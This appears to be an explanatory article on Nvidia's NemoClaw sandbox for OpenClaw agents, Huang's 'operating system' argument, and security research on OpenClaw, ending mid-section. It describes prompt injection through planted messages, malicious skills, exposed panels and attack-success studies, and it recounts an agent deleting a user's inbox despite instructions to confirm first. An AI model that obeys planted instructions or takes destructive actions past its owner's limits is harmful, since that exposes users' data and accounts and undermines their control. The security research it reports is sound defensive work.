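# Nvidia NemoClaw: security controls and local models for OpenClaw agents

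## OpenClaw and Nvidia's March 2026 announcement

NemoClaw is an open-source software package from Nvidia for running AI agents under restrictions. Nvidia announced it on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its annual developer conference in San Jose, California. The package runs OpenClaw in a restricted environment called OpenShell and connects it to a language model. OpenClaw is a free personal agent that had spread very quickly in the weeks before the announcement.

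Here, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running a command or sending a message, to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a file, an agent can open the file, change it and email it to somebody. People want agents because they can act in this way, which is also why they might want to restrict what agents can do.

### An OpenClaw task from start to finish

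Typical jobs for OpenClaw include sorting the files on a computer and doing research online, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks describes another in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, where the user asks the agent to read the day's Telegram messages and send back a to-do list.

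A language model alone can't carry out this request, because it only takes in and produces text and has no means of opening a Telegram account. The software around the model, which developers call a harness, supplies the tools, the memory and the working loop. OpenClaw is a harness, and together with a model it makes an agent. The harness runs on the user's own machine, but the model often runs elsewhere. For example, freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* has the reader get a key to Anthropic's cloud service before starting.

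OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation page describes what happens next. OpenClaw receives the message and assigns it to a session, a stored conversation that it processes one turn at a time. It then assembles the text for the model: standing instructions, a list of available skills, some background files, and the conversation, ending with the new request. The model requests a tool, in this case one that fetches recent Telegram messages. OpenClaw checks that the request is in the expected form, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model, which may request another tool or write its answer. The run ends once OpenClaw has delivered the finished list to the user's chat. The user sees only the original message and the reply, though the model may have used several tools in between without anyone watching.

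Skills give the agent instructions for new tasks. Each skill is a folder containing an instruction file and sometimes code. To save space, OpenClaw gives the model only each skill's name, description and file location. Each entry takes up 97 characters plus the length of those fields, according to the formula in OpenClaw's *Skills*. Users can write their own skills or download other people's from ClawHub, a public registry. The documentation advises users to treat downloaded skills as untrusted code and read them before use.

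An agent can also add skills while it works if it has permission to write to the skill folders, because OpenClaw watches those folders by default and picks up changed files at the next turn. This is roughly what Nvidia means by "self-evolving" in its publicity. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community* quotes Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, telling reporters that OpenClaw was a framework for "long running, self evolving agents, or what we now call claws".

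Suppose one of the Telegram messages comes from a stranger and contains, below a cheerful greeting, an instruction to copy a folder to a website. The model receives both the owner's request and the stranger's message as text, so it may follow the stranger's instruction too. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a message, web page or file for instructions. Palo Alto Networks gives the hypothetical example of a payload inside a forwarded "Good morning" message. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that even if only the owner can message the agent, the emails, attachments and search results it reads can carry the same kind of instructions.

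OpenClaw wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted, and newer models follow planted instructions less often. The documentation cites a public contest of 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model is current, but the scoring was lenient, since an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. In other published tests, attackers who adapted to each defense succeeded more than 80% of the time. Attackers also get many attempts against an agent that reads everything its owner receives.

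For these reasons, OpenClaw's developers recommend using a strong model and backing it with hard limits that apply regardless of the model's output. OpenClaw has its own sandbox (an environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact), but it is off by default. Nvidia set out to package limits of this kind.

### From side project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, a developer then working from home in Austria, built the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project. He was annoyed that no such program existed, so he "prompted it into existence", according to the OpenClaw Foundation, which now looks after the project. The program was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and had already become OpenClaw when MacStories published *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* in February 2026, barely a month after the program's launch.

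Figures for OpenClaw's growth come mostly from enthusiasts. In mid-February a user's blog, Rentier Digital's *Peter Steinberger Chose OpenAI Over Meta*, credited it with 180,000 stars, or public bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By mid-2026 the foundation was reporting 4.5 million new claws every week. It didn't define a new claw, and the count may well include people who try the program for an afternoon and delete it, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents are in use. There is less doubt about how fast OpenClaw has grown than about its size. Nvidia and the foundation both describe it as the fastest-growing project of its kind on record.

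On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source, with OpenAI's continued support. In a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger wrote that the next goal was "an agent that even my mum can use" and would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

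The foundation has since become an American non-profit and hired the project's first full-time staff. It hopes to make OpenClaw "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral platform that can run any lab's model. The obvious weakness in that neutrality is the project's ties to OpenAI. Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially technical ones, while leading a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors (the University of Michigan is the largest). OpenAI has promised to respect the project's independence, but the MIT license is probably the better guarantee, because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so a dissatisfied group could continue the project without OpenAI. The foundation describes Nvidia as a partner because of NemoClaw, but doesn't list it among its named donors.

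### The reports of a competitor

On Monday 9 March, a week before the conference, *Wired* reported that Nvidia was preparing an open-source agent platform called NemoClaw. The date is inferred from The New Stack's *Nvidia plans NemoClaw launch, an open-source platform for AI agents* (2026), published the next day. Nvidia had been pitching the platform to business software companies, which could use it to send out agents to do work for their employees whether or not their products ran on Nvidia's chips, according to the passages reproduced in Briefly's *Nvidia Is Planning to Launch an Open-Source AI Agent Platform*. Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike were reportedly in talks, but it was unclear what they would gain.

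The Next Web (2026) expected Nvidia to offer a version of the OpenClaw idea that companies could safely use, at a time when Meta and other large firms had banned OpenClaw from their work computers. That was more accurate than the coverage from several outlets that saw NemoClaw as a challenge to Steinberger's program. Ars Technica's *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026) said NemoClaw "would be a direct competitor", and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly building its own AI agent to compete with OpenClaw* described it similarly.

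Nvidia built NemoClaw around OpenClaw rather than writing a rival agent. Ríos (2026), in *NemoClaw lets NVIDIA join the AI Agent race*, called it an "enterprise-grade distribution of OpenClaw". "Distribution" is accurate in the sense that companies package and support Linux without having invented it. Nvidia's own warnings showed that "enterprise-grade" was premature.

### What Nvidia announced

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented NemoClaw in the conference keynote and compared OpenClaw to the operating systems of personal computers. The company's launch post, *Introducing NVIDIA NemoClaw*, is more modest and describes a stack that "simplifies running OpenClaw always-on assistants more safely, with a single command". Nvidia promised an agent safer than a bare OpenClaw but set no absolute standard for safety.

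The command downloads an installer script from Nvidia's website and runs it immediately. The user must already have Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, and then answers a setup wizard's questions about models and rules. The installer creates a new copy of OpenClaw inside the sandbox. Nvidia also suggested asking an existing agent to install NemoClaw, which is odd if that agent is unrestricted, because it would be setting up its own restrictions.

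Nvidia promised security guardrails based on policies, which are written rules about what an agent may access, and said these would give users control over their data and their agents' behavior. To support its privacy claim, Nvidia lets users run an open model, such as one from its Nemotron family, on a machine at home. A component called the privacy router connects the agent to more powerful cloud models when the rules allow it.

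This privacy covers only the work that the local model does. The example installation in the project's code repository (Nvidia, 2026) uses a Nemotron model on Nvidia's own servers, so a user who copied it for the Telegram task would be sending the text of those messages to Nvidia. Running the model at home also carries a security risk, because most home computers can run only small models, which the OpenClaw developers say are easier to hijack.

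Steinberger has since endorsed the claims in the foundation's post, signed "Dave & Peter". The post credits NemoClaw with letting anyone run "a private, always-on claw on their own hardware".

The launch post listed clouds, companies' own data centers, and a range of Nvidia machines: PCs with RTX graphics chips and two desktop AI computers, the DGX Spark and the larger DGX Station. But NemoClaw does not require Nvidia hardware, as *Wired*'s sources had correctly said. By May 2026 the minimum requirements in the repository were four virtual processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space, with no graphics chip. Linux was the main tested system, and Nvidia had also tested Macs with Apple's own chips and Windows machines, with some limitations. Nvidia's hardware is most useful when the user wants to run the model locally as well as the agent.

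Nvidia released NemoClaw as alpha software, an early version meant for trial and feedback. Quartz's *Nvidia wants in on the OpenClaw craze* (2026) presented the launch as a way to bring OpenClaw agents to businesses, but the repository called the software "not production-ready". Nvidia's documentation also warns, "Do not use this software in production environments."

The warning still applied seven months later. Nvidia's *Release Notes* (2026) for 15 October, which cover version 0.0.135, the fifth release in ten days, describe NemoClaw as an early preview. The foundation reports that Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes, which all make engineering software, are building "autonomous AI engineers" on NemoClaw. Building and testing are consistent with the warning, but a company that ran such an agent on live systems would be going against Nvidia's written advice.

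### OpenClaw, OpenShell and NemoClaw

Press coverage often confuses OpenClaw, OpenShell and NemoClaw, which are three different pieces of software. Nvidia's *Ecosystem*, a page of the NemoClaw documentation, describes what each one does, and the Telegram task illustrates the division fairly well. OpenClaw is the assistant. It takes the request, calls the tools, stores the conversation and sends back the list. OpenShell is the runtime environment for the assistant. When OpenClaw tries to open a file or contact Telegram's servers, OpenShell checks the attempt against the policy. It also routes requests to the model. NemoClaw does most of its work before the first message arrives. It sets up the sandbox, puts OpenClaw into it, supplies a default policy and connects the chosen model.

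OpenClaw and OpenShell can each be used without NemoClaw. OpenClaw runs well directly on a machine, without a sandbox, which is how most of its early users ran it and where the security worries began. OpenShell can run other programs in a sandbox, and it comes with a simpler ready-made sandbox for OpenClaw that a developer can start with one command. NemoClaw mainly adds tighter default rules and automatic setup to that sandbox. Nvidia recommends NemoClaw to people who want a standard installation, and OpenShell alone to those who would rather assemble their own.

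OpenShell and NemoClaw are part of the Nvidia Agent Toolkit, the company's collection of open models, libraries and runtimes for building agents. OpenClaw is an outside project that NemoClaw brings into the toolkit.

The meaning of "NemoClaw" has also widened since March. On its product page in December 2026, Nvidia defines NemoClaw as a collection of blueprints, which are ready-made configurations that each combine a model, a harness, tools and a runtime. OpenClaw is now one of three available harnesses, along with Hermes from Nous Research and Deep Agents from LangChain. The install command still fetches OpenClaw by default, while the other two need an extra setting.

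## Jensen Huang's case for OpenClaw as an operating system for personal AI

Several reporters had expected Nvidia to write its own agent. Jensen Huang explained in the GTC keynote why it backed Steinberger's OpenClaw instead. He argued that OpenClaw was becoming for agents what Windows had been for personal computers. VentureBeat (2026) quotes his launch statement: "OpenClaw is the operating system for personal AI."

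### The argument

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, stands between a computer's hardware and its programs. It shares out processor time and memory, stores files, and passes along keystrokes and network traffic. It also stops programs and users from interfering with one another. A programmer who writes for Windows doesn't need to know what make of disk the customer owns.

Huang described OpenClaw in the same vocabulary. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, he lists the resources it manages: tools, file systems and language models. It can schedule work, including "cron jobs", which are tasks that start at set times. It can break a request into steps and hand some of them to subagents, and it communicates with its owner by voice, text or email. Huang then remarked that he had just described an operating system. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

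1. An operating system manages resources, schedules work and handles input and output for the programs on a computer.
2. OpenClaw does the same for agents.
3. So OpenClaw is, in effect, the operating system of a new kind of computer.
4. When earlier common platforms arrived (Linux, HTML, and Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines), every company needed a strategy for them.
5. OpenClaw is spreading faster than these did.
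6. So every company needs an OpenClaw strategy.

Huang's conclusion has a strong and a weak form. According to Nvidia's own account of the keynote (Nvidia, 2026), he told every company to have an OpenClaw strategy. On stage, he immediately went on to call this "an agentic system strategy", which is a much weaker demand because a company could take agents seriously and use another harness. Steps 1 to 3 support only the weak form, because a program can work like an operating system without becoming the one everybody shares. The strong form depends on steps 4 and 5. Nvidia has since hedged on the strong form by adding Hermes and Deep Agents to NemoClaw.

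Software companies now sell tools for people to use. Huang expects all of them to rent out specialized agents as well, which would make what he called a $2 trillion industry much larger.

### How far the comparison holds

Like Windows, OpenClaw manages resources, though mostly different ones. It manages the model's limited space for text and its access to tools. The host system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, still manages processor time, memory, disks and network connections, so it handles the saving when an agent saves a file. The comparison with Windows can still hold, because early versions of Windows also ran on top of another operating system, MS-DOS.

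Scheduling is similar. OpenClaw queues messages and has its own timer for recurring jobs, so a user can ask for a to-do list every morning at seven. But an operating system also interrupts running programs many times a second so that none of them can monopolize the processor, and OpenClaw leaves that to the host. It also needs the host to be awake, so a laptop that is asleep at seven won't produce a list.

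Windows was valuable to programmers because it gave them a fixed set of commands for reading files, drawing on the screen and printing, which worked on any maker's PC. OpenClaw lets a user replace one lab's model with another's and keep the same tools, memory and chat accounts, much as a Windows user can change printers. The interface for add-ons is looser because the model has to interpret a skill's instructions, so a skill that works with one model may fail with another. The platform is also still changing as developers write for it. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists memory, skills, automations, plugins and security among the features that the September release changed.

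The comparison is weakest on permissions. Windows and Linux give each user account its own rights and stop ordinary programs from reading each other's memory. By default, OpenClaw acts with the rights of whoever started it. Quartz called this a structural vulnerability, because agents need broad permissions over files and accounts to work.

After making his case, Huang said there was "just one catch", which was that an agent on a company's network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world. "Obviously this can't possibly be allowed," he said, and he presented OpenShell as the remedy. By his account, then, a separate program provides a basic function of an operating system. He said that Nvidia had integrated OpenShell into OpenClaw, but OpenClaw still runs without it. It would be more accurate to say that OpenClaw, OpenShell and the host together act as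 an operating system for agents. That description also suits Nvidia's interests, because it makes something like NemoClaw necessary.

OpenClaw most resembles Windows in its ecosystem of add-ons. More users attract more people to write skills for ClawHub, which makes OpenClaw more useful. But programs written for Windows generally ran only on Windows, which kept customers from leaving. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions that another harness can probably use with little change, so OpenClaw users can switch more easily.

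### Linux, HTML, Windows and the growth claim

Huang said in the keynote that OpenClaw had exceeded in a few weeks what Linux did in 30 years. The available evidence for this is stars on GitHub. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project* reports more than 224,000 stars for OpenClaw and 218,000 for the Linux kernel. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* reports that a week later OpenClaw had passed 250,000 stars and overtaken React, a popular library for building web pages. That made it the most-starred software project on the site, excluding "aggregators".

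Tianzhou calls this the fastest star growth in GitHub's history. It shows that OpenClaw attracted impressive attention, but stars are a poor way to compare it with Linux. Starring a project takes one click. GitHub introduced stars in 2012, when Linux was already about 21 years old, and most people who depend on Linux use it through an Android phone or a web server and have never visited the kernel's GitHub page.

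At a Morgan Stanley conference in early March, Huang called OpenClaw "the single most downloaded open source software in history" and said this had taken three weeks, as Operator's *NVIDIA CEO Says OpenClaw Did in 3 Weeks What Linux Took* reports. Star counts can't establish that because they don't measure downloads, and Tianzhou puts the climb from zero to first place in stars at just under four months. The foundation's count of new claws doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw regularly. Step 5 is therefore true of the attention OpenClaw has received, but unproven for its use.

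The Linux comparison works better for licensing. Companies could build on Linux without depending on a single seller, and OpenClaw's MIT license gives them similar freedom. HTML is a more awkward comparison because it is a format, not a program. It spread because browsers from rival companies could all read the same page. The equivalent for agents would be a standard that many harnesses follow, which could succeed even if OpenClaw lost its lead. Kubernetes fits better than HTML. Like OpenClaw, it runs on top of an operating system and starts and schedules other programs, and a foundation oversees it.

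People had been buying personal computers for years before Microsoft released Windows in 1985, although Huang credited Windows with making them possible. Windows gave most personal computers a common platform, which Microsoft owned and charged for. Fierce Network reports that Huang also included the Mac in the comparison, which if anything weakens the case for a single OpenClaw strategy. Windows and the Mac shared a market despite being incompatible, so several harnesses may also share the market for personal AI.

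Huang also called OpenClaw "definitely the next ChatGPT" in an interview with CNBC's Jim Cramer during the conference, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). ChatGPT showed the public what language models could do, and it soon had strong competitors. A company that accepts this comparison has good reason to try agents, but less reason to commit to OpenClaw.

### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia sells chips for inference, which is running a trained model to get an answer, and agents need a lot of it. A chatbot runs its model only when someone asks a question, but an agent may call its model many times to produce one to-do list, and an always-on agent can keep working overnight. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's CEO Says OpenClaw Did in 3 Weeks What Linux Took* that Huang told the Morgan Stanley audience agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens, the short words or pieces of words that models read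 and write. The true multiple must vary enormously with the task, but even a tenth of Huang's figure would mean a huge increase in demand for computing.

Huang turned from OpenClaw to tokens within minutes in the keynote. He put an Nvidia engineer's base pay at a few hundred thousand dollars a year and imagined giving every engineer an annual token budget worth about half that, so that they could do ten times as much. The tokens would come from "AI factories", Nvidia's name for the data centers it helps build to run AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), whose headline was a forecast of $1 trillion in chip sales, quotes Huang as saying that "the inflection point of inference has arrived" because AI can finally do productive work.

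Nvidia also sells the hardware people need to run their agent's model at home. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) described NemoClaw as a bet that the software would pair well with Nvidia's desktop machines, the DGX Spark and DGX Station. Developers would build agents locally and then move them to the cloud, so Nvidia could profit at both stages. The article called it "almost comical" that the world's most valuable company would replicate OpenClaw, but argued that Nvidia needed a local option after Huang had praised the program so highly. Nvidia was still linking agents to its hardware at its Berlin conference in October, where it promoted RTX Spark, which 网易科技's *从GPU到机器人，英伟达正在押注AI的下半场* (2026) describes as a personal computer designed specifically for local AI.

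Vanian (2026), in *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*, reported a worry that OpenClaw's success would lead customers to see models as largely interchangeable. If users can switch models freely, competition should push down the price of models. Every model would still need chips to run on, so this would suit Nvidia better than it would suit a company that sells access to its own model.

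Nvidia replies that the stack is open. NemoClaw's code is free, it can use local or cloud models, and it doesn't require an Nvidia graphics chip. Huang has also said that OpenClaw runs throughout Nvidia, where it helps develop tools and write code, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026).

Huang made the general case in September at the All-In Summit, a technology and business conference. *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* (龙, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia wanted to help the whole ecosystem succeed instead of taking a share of it, and that the company invents what others need and lets them build on it. His examples included cuDNN, a library that AI frameworks use to run on Nvidia's chips.

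That month Nvidia also announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models with revenue of only $150 million a year, for about $14 billion. It promised that developers there would not have to use Nvidia's computing resources. Despite this promise, *黄仁勋140亿美元豪赌一只鸭* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, concluded that Nvidia was paying for control of the whole path from chips to model distribution.

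Openness is a good answer to the charge that NemoClaw locks people in, but Nvidia still has a commercial motive. In his keynote, Huang described CUDA, the software platform for programming Nvidia's chips, as a "flywheel" in which more machines running it attract more developers, whose inventions create new markets and lead to more machine sales. Free software that makes agents popular could also increase sales without obliging anyone to buy anything. This motive doesn't make the operating system argument false, but it is a reason to want better evidence for the claims that rest on Huang's word, such as the download record and the factor of 1,000.

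### From personal computers to robots

Huang broadened the claim in later speeches. In June, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, he linked the cloud, the PC, the car and the humanoid robot to one agentic blueprint, according to James (2026), in *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'*. Moore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics*, reported that Huang praised OpenClaw and called for controls at a "Build a Claw" event in London in October. In Huang's example, an agent making an omelet needs a frying pan but not a chainsaw.

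DoNews' *黄仁勋称OpenClaw为首个可信智能体运行框架* (2026) adds that Huang called OpenClaw the first truly trustworthy harness. DoNews labels the item as machine-generated, so the wording may be unreliable. If Huang did say this, he went well beyond the March keynote and beyond what OpenClaw's default settings justify.

OpenClaw would also need other software to run a robot. 虎嗅网's article describes Microduck, a $399 walking robot from Hugging Face that adjusts its motors 50 times a second. A large language model usually takes much longer than that to answer. OpenClaw could plausibly tell such a robot to pick up a cloth, but a separate controller would have to keep it on its feet. Nvidia's financial interest in robots is mostly in future revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts Nvidia's current revenue from robots, cars and drones at about $10 billion a year, out of roughly $303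 billion.

Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in focus* that behavioral drift also came up in the October remarks. The term usually means that an agent's conduct gradually moves away from what its owner intended. Liang lists sandboxes, permissions, monitoring and hardware controls as Nvidia's means of containing it. Drift complicates the comparison with an operating system, because an ordinary program will probably behave the same way until somebody updates it. An agent that adds to its memory and writes new skills may change without an update, so its owner can't rely on approving it once.

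Huang doesn't appear to have withdrawn the March claim, but his emphasis has moved from what agents make possible to what should restrain them. In a Y Combinator interview that 量子位's *黄仁勋：不玩𝕏是我太内向，现在为AI必须站出来* (2026) published in August, he suggested that controllability could be the next big breakthrough for agents. In September he told CNBC that companies can't have agents "roam around and drift around the company", and he called Nvidia's new safety platform "a browser for agents", as Leswing (2026), in *Nvidia releases software platform to stop AI agents from misbehaving*, reports. The image is apt, since a browser runs code from strangers' websites while keeping it away from the rest of the computer. By 2 December, in Washington, he was urging minimum permissions, continuous monitoring and adversarial tests, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards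 at GTC Washington, D.C.*

Permissions were a "catch" in March and a main theme by the end of the year. That change corrects the weakest part of the original comparison, but it also raises the issue of Nvidia's interests again. Wright (2026), in *The Least Worried Man in AI Has a Plan*, observed that Nvidia was promoting its platform as an industry standard while Huang dismissed calls for regulation. If agents need permissions as badly as Huang now argues, whoever sets the standard for those permissions will have considerable influence over everyone else's agents, and Nvidia wants its platform to be that standard.

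## Security risks of running OpenClaw without added controls

Most of the evidence about OpenClaw's dangers comes from sources other than Nvidia, which benefits if people believe that agents need restraints. Security companies were reporting problems weeks before Nvidia announced NemoClaw, and several university teams have since attacked OpenClaw in tests.

### Why an agent is riskier than a chatbot

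A misleading message can cause OpenClaw to take a harmful action, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to OpenClaw's tools, its memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, and its access to the operating system.

OpenClaw's most powerful tool is the command line, which lets the agent run almost any program its owner can. It is hard to limit this access to useful actions. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that can install the software a project needs can also download and run an attacker's software. OpenClaw also holds passwords and access keys for the accounts it works with, so whoever controls the agent can use those accounts without breaking into them separately.

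OpenClaw's memory can make a single mistake permanent. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogs attacks on computer systems, investigated OpenClaw in February and found that the agent stored its owner's commands, text from web pages and skill output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Skills ran with all of the agent's permissions and could write to that memory. The same agent read untrusted material and carried out powerful actions, and it didn't need approval for destructive ones.

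*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, summarizes Microsoft's advice to keep OpenClaw away from main work and personal accounts. Microsoft recommended using at least a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and login details with few privileges. These precautions limit the damage OpenClaw can do, but they also take away much of what people want from a personal agent, such as sorting their email, which requires access to their account.

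### Four routes to harm

**Hostile content.** Prompt injection attacks an agent through the content it reads. In a demonstration that MITRE dates to 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used one malicious web page to plant instructions that stayed with the agent after it left the page. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

**Malicious skills.** The owner installs an attacker's skill, believing it to be useful. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. The count later rose to 824 as the registry grew. Some of the skills stole passwords, and others gave attackers remote control.

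Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, then studied 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of them as malicious and 25,504 (38%) as suspicious, though a legitimate skill may look suspicious simply because it needs extensive access. The three scanners that inform the review rarely agreed, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of them. Since a language model gave the final verdicts, neither count is a reliable measure of how many skills are dangerous.

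A skill can also become malicious after people have come to trust it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. The report concerns AI skills in general, and it is unclear how many OpenClaw users installed the cloned ones.

**Exposed installations.** By default, OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The documentation recommends a protected connection for remote access, but many owners put the panel directly on the public internet. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of the 21,639 still required an access token, so a stranger who found the panel couldn't necessarily use it.

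Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that another company, SecurityScorecard, found exposed panels at 28,663 addresses and judged that attackers could remotely take over 12,812 installations. By 12 February, its count had passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). These figures count exposed systems, not break-ins. But in a case that MITRE dates to 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of exposed panels, read the credentials for connected applications, and gained full control of the container running OpenClaw.

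Even when the panel was private, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker take over the owner's computer if the owner clicked one malicious link. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation.

OpenClaw can cause damage through its own mistakes, without an attacker. In the best-known case, in February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told the agent to confirm before acting. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes only an attempt to delete emails despite commands to stop.

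Yue had already removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find. She suspected that her inbox was too large, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a long task fills the model's limited space for text, OpenClaw compresses the earlier material and can lose an instruction, which is probably what happened to hers. An agent may also misread an instruction it remembers. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks an agent to organize old emails and finds that it has deleted them as expired.

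### OpenClaw and five variants on 205 test cases

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers OpenClaw, run with two different models, and five products that Chinese companies have built on it. Its 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the usual course of a cyberattack, from gathering information about a target to stealing data and doing damage. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the harmful request.

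| Agent | Successful attacks out of 205 | Highest category | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | Reconnaissance, 71.4% | Four categories at 0% |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | Reconnaissance, 85.7% | Execution, 0% |
| QClaw (Tencent) | 113 (55.1%) | Reconnaissance, 100% | Impact, 13.3% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | 102 (49.8%) | Reconnaissance, 92.9% | Persistence, 10.0% |
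| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | 84 (41.0%) | Reconnaissance, 100% | Exfiltration, 0% |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | 61 (29.8%) | Discovery, 75.9% | Resource development, 0% |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | 33 (16.1%) | Reconnaissance, 50.0% | Five categories at 0% |

Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and discovery (exploring a system from the inside) account for 26 of the 40 successes against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini. Many of these requests are ambiguous. A system administrator may have good reason to ask for a computer's network settings, and an agent that refused would be irritating to use. With this model, OpenClaw refused every request in four categories that are more clearly harmful, including stealing credentials and sending data out (exfiltration). But it carried out three of the 15 requests in the impact category, which covers destroying data and disrupting services.

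More attacks succeeded against QClaw than against OpenClaw, and they were more serious. They included 12 of 14 credential cases and 12 of 15 exfiltration cases, which are much harder to explain as routine maintenance. But QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Tencent's changes. KimiClaw offers a fairer comparison because it used the same Kimi K2.5 model as the second OpenClaw setup. It allowed 84 attacks, compared with 50 for that setup. The gap was widest in lateral movement, or spreading to other machines, where 66.7% of attacks succeeded on KimiClaw and 8.3% on OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that both the harness and the model affect security.

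### Six models with and without an approval layer

Shan and colleagues tested OpenClaw with six different models on 47 scenarios in six categories, including hidden instructions, attempts to leave the permitted folder and attempts to gain higher privileges. They then repeated the scenarios with an added defense that checks each tool request before it runs. The defense allows requests it recognizes as safe, blocks those it rates critical, and holds medium- and high-risk ones for a person to approve, refusing them if nobody answers.

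| Model | Scenarios blocked by OpenClaw and the model | Scenarios blocked with the added defense |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the added defense. The defense blocked eight more scenarios with GPT 5.3 Codex, the largest gain, but only one more each with Gemini and DeepSeek. It mainly checks for known patterns and judges each request separately, so it can miss an unfamiliar attack or one spread over several harmless-looking steps. The trial also did not test how well real operators would handle approval requests, which Shan and colleagues leave to future work. An owner who sees dozens of these requests a day may stop reading them.

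Attempts to leave the permitted folder were among the hardest to stop, with an average block rate of 17% across only three scenarios. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly give 17% as the average for all 47 scenarios. The overall average was about 45% across the six models without the added defense.

For safety, Shan and colleagues simulated some of the most dangerous actions, intercepted network requests and redirected attempts to write to system folders. Their results therefore show what the agent tried to do. This is a fair test of its judgment, but it does not measure the damage a real attack would cause.

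The two studies also show how much a success rate depends on the choice of attacks. OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 withstood 155 of the 205 cases in the broader comparison, or about 76%, but only 13 of these 47. Neither figure measures a typical owner's chance of suffering an attack, since nobody knows how often real attackers try each kind.

### Attacks that last beyond one conversation

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) also tested OpenClaw, connecting it to working accounts on Gmail and the payment service Stripe, and to the files on a Mac Mini. They tried 12 kinds of harm with four models and verified the results outside OpenClaw, for example by checking with Stripe that a refund had gone through. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without first asking for confirmation.

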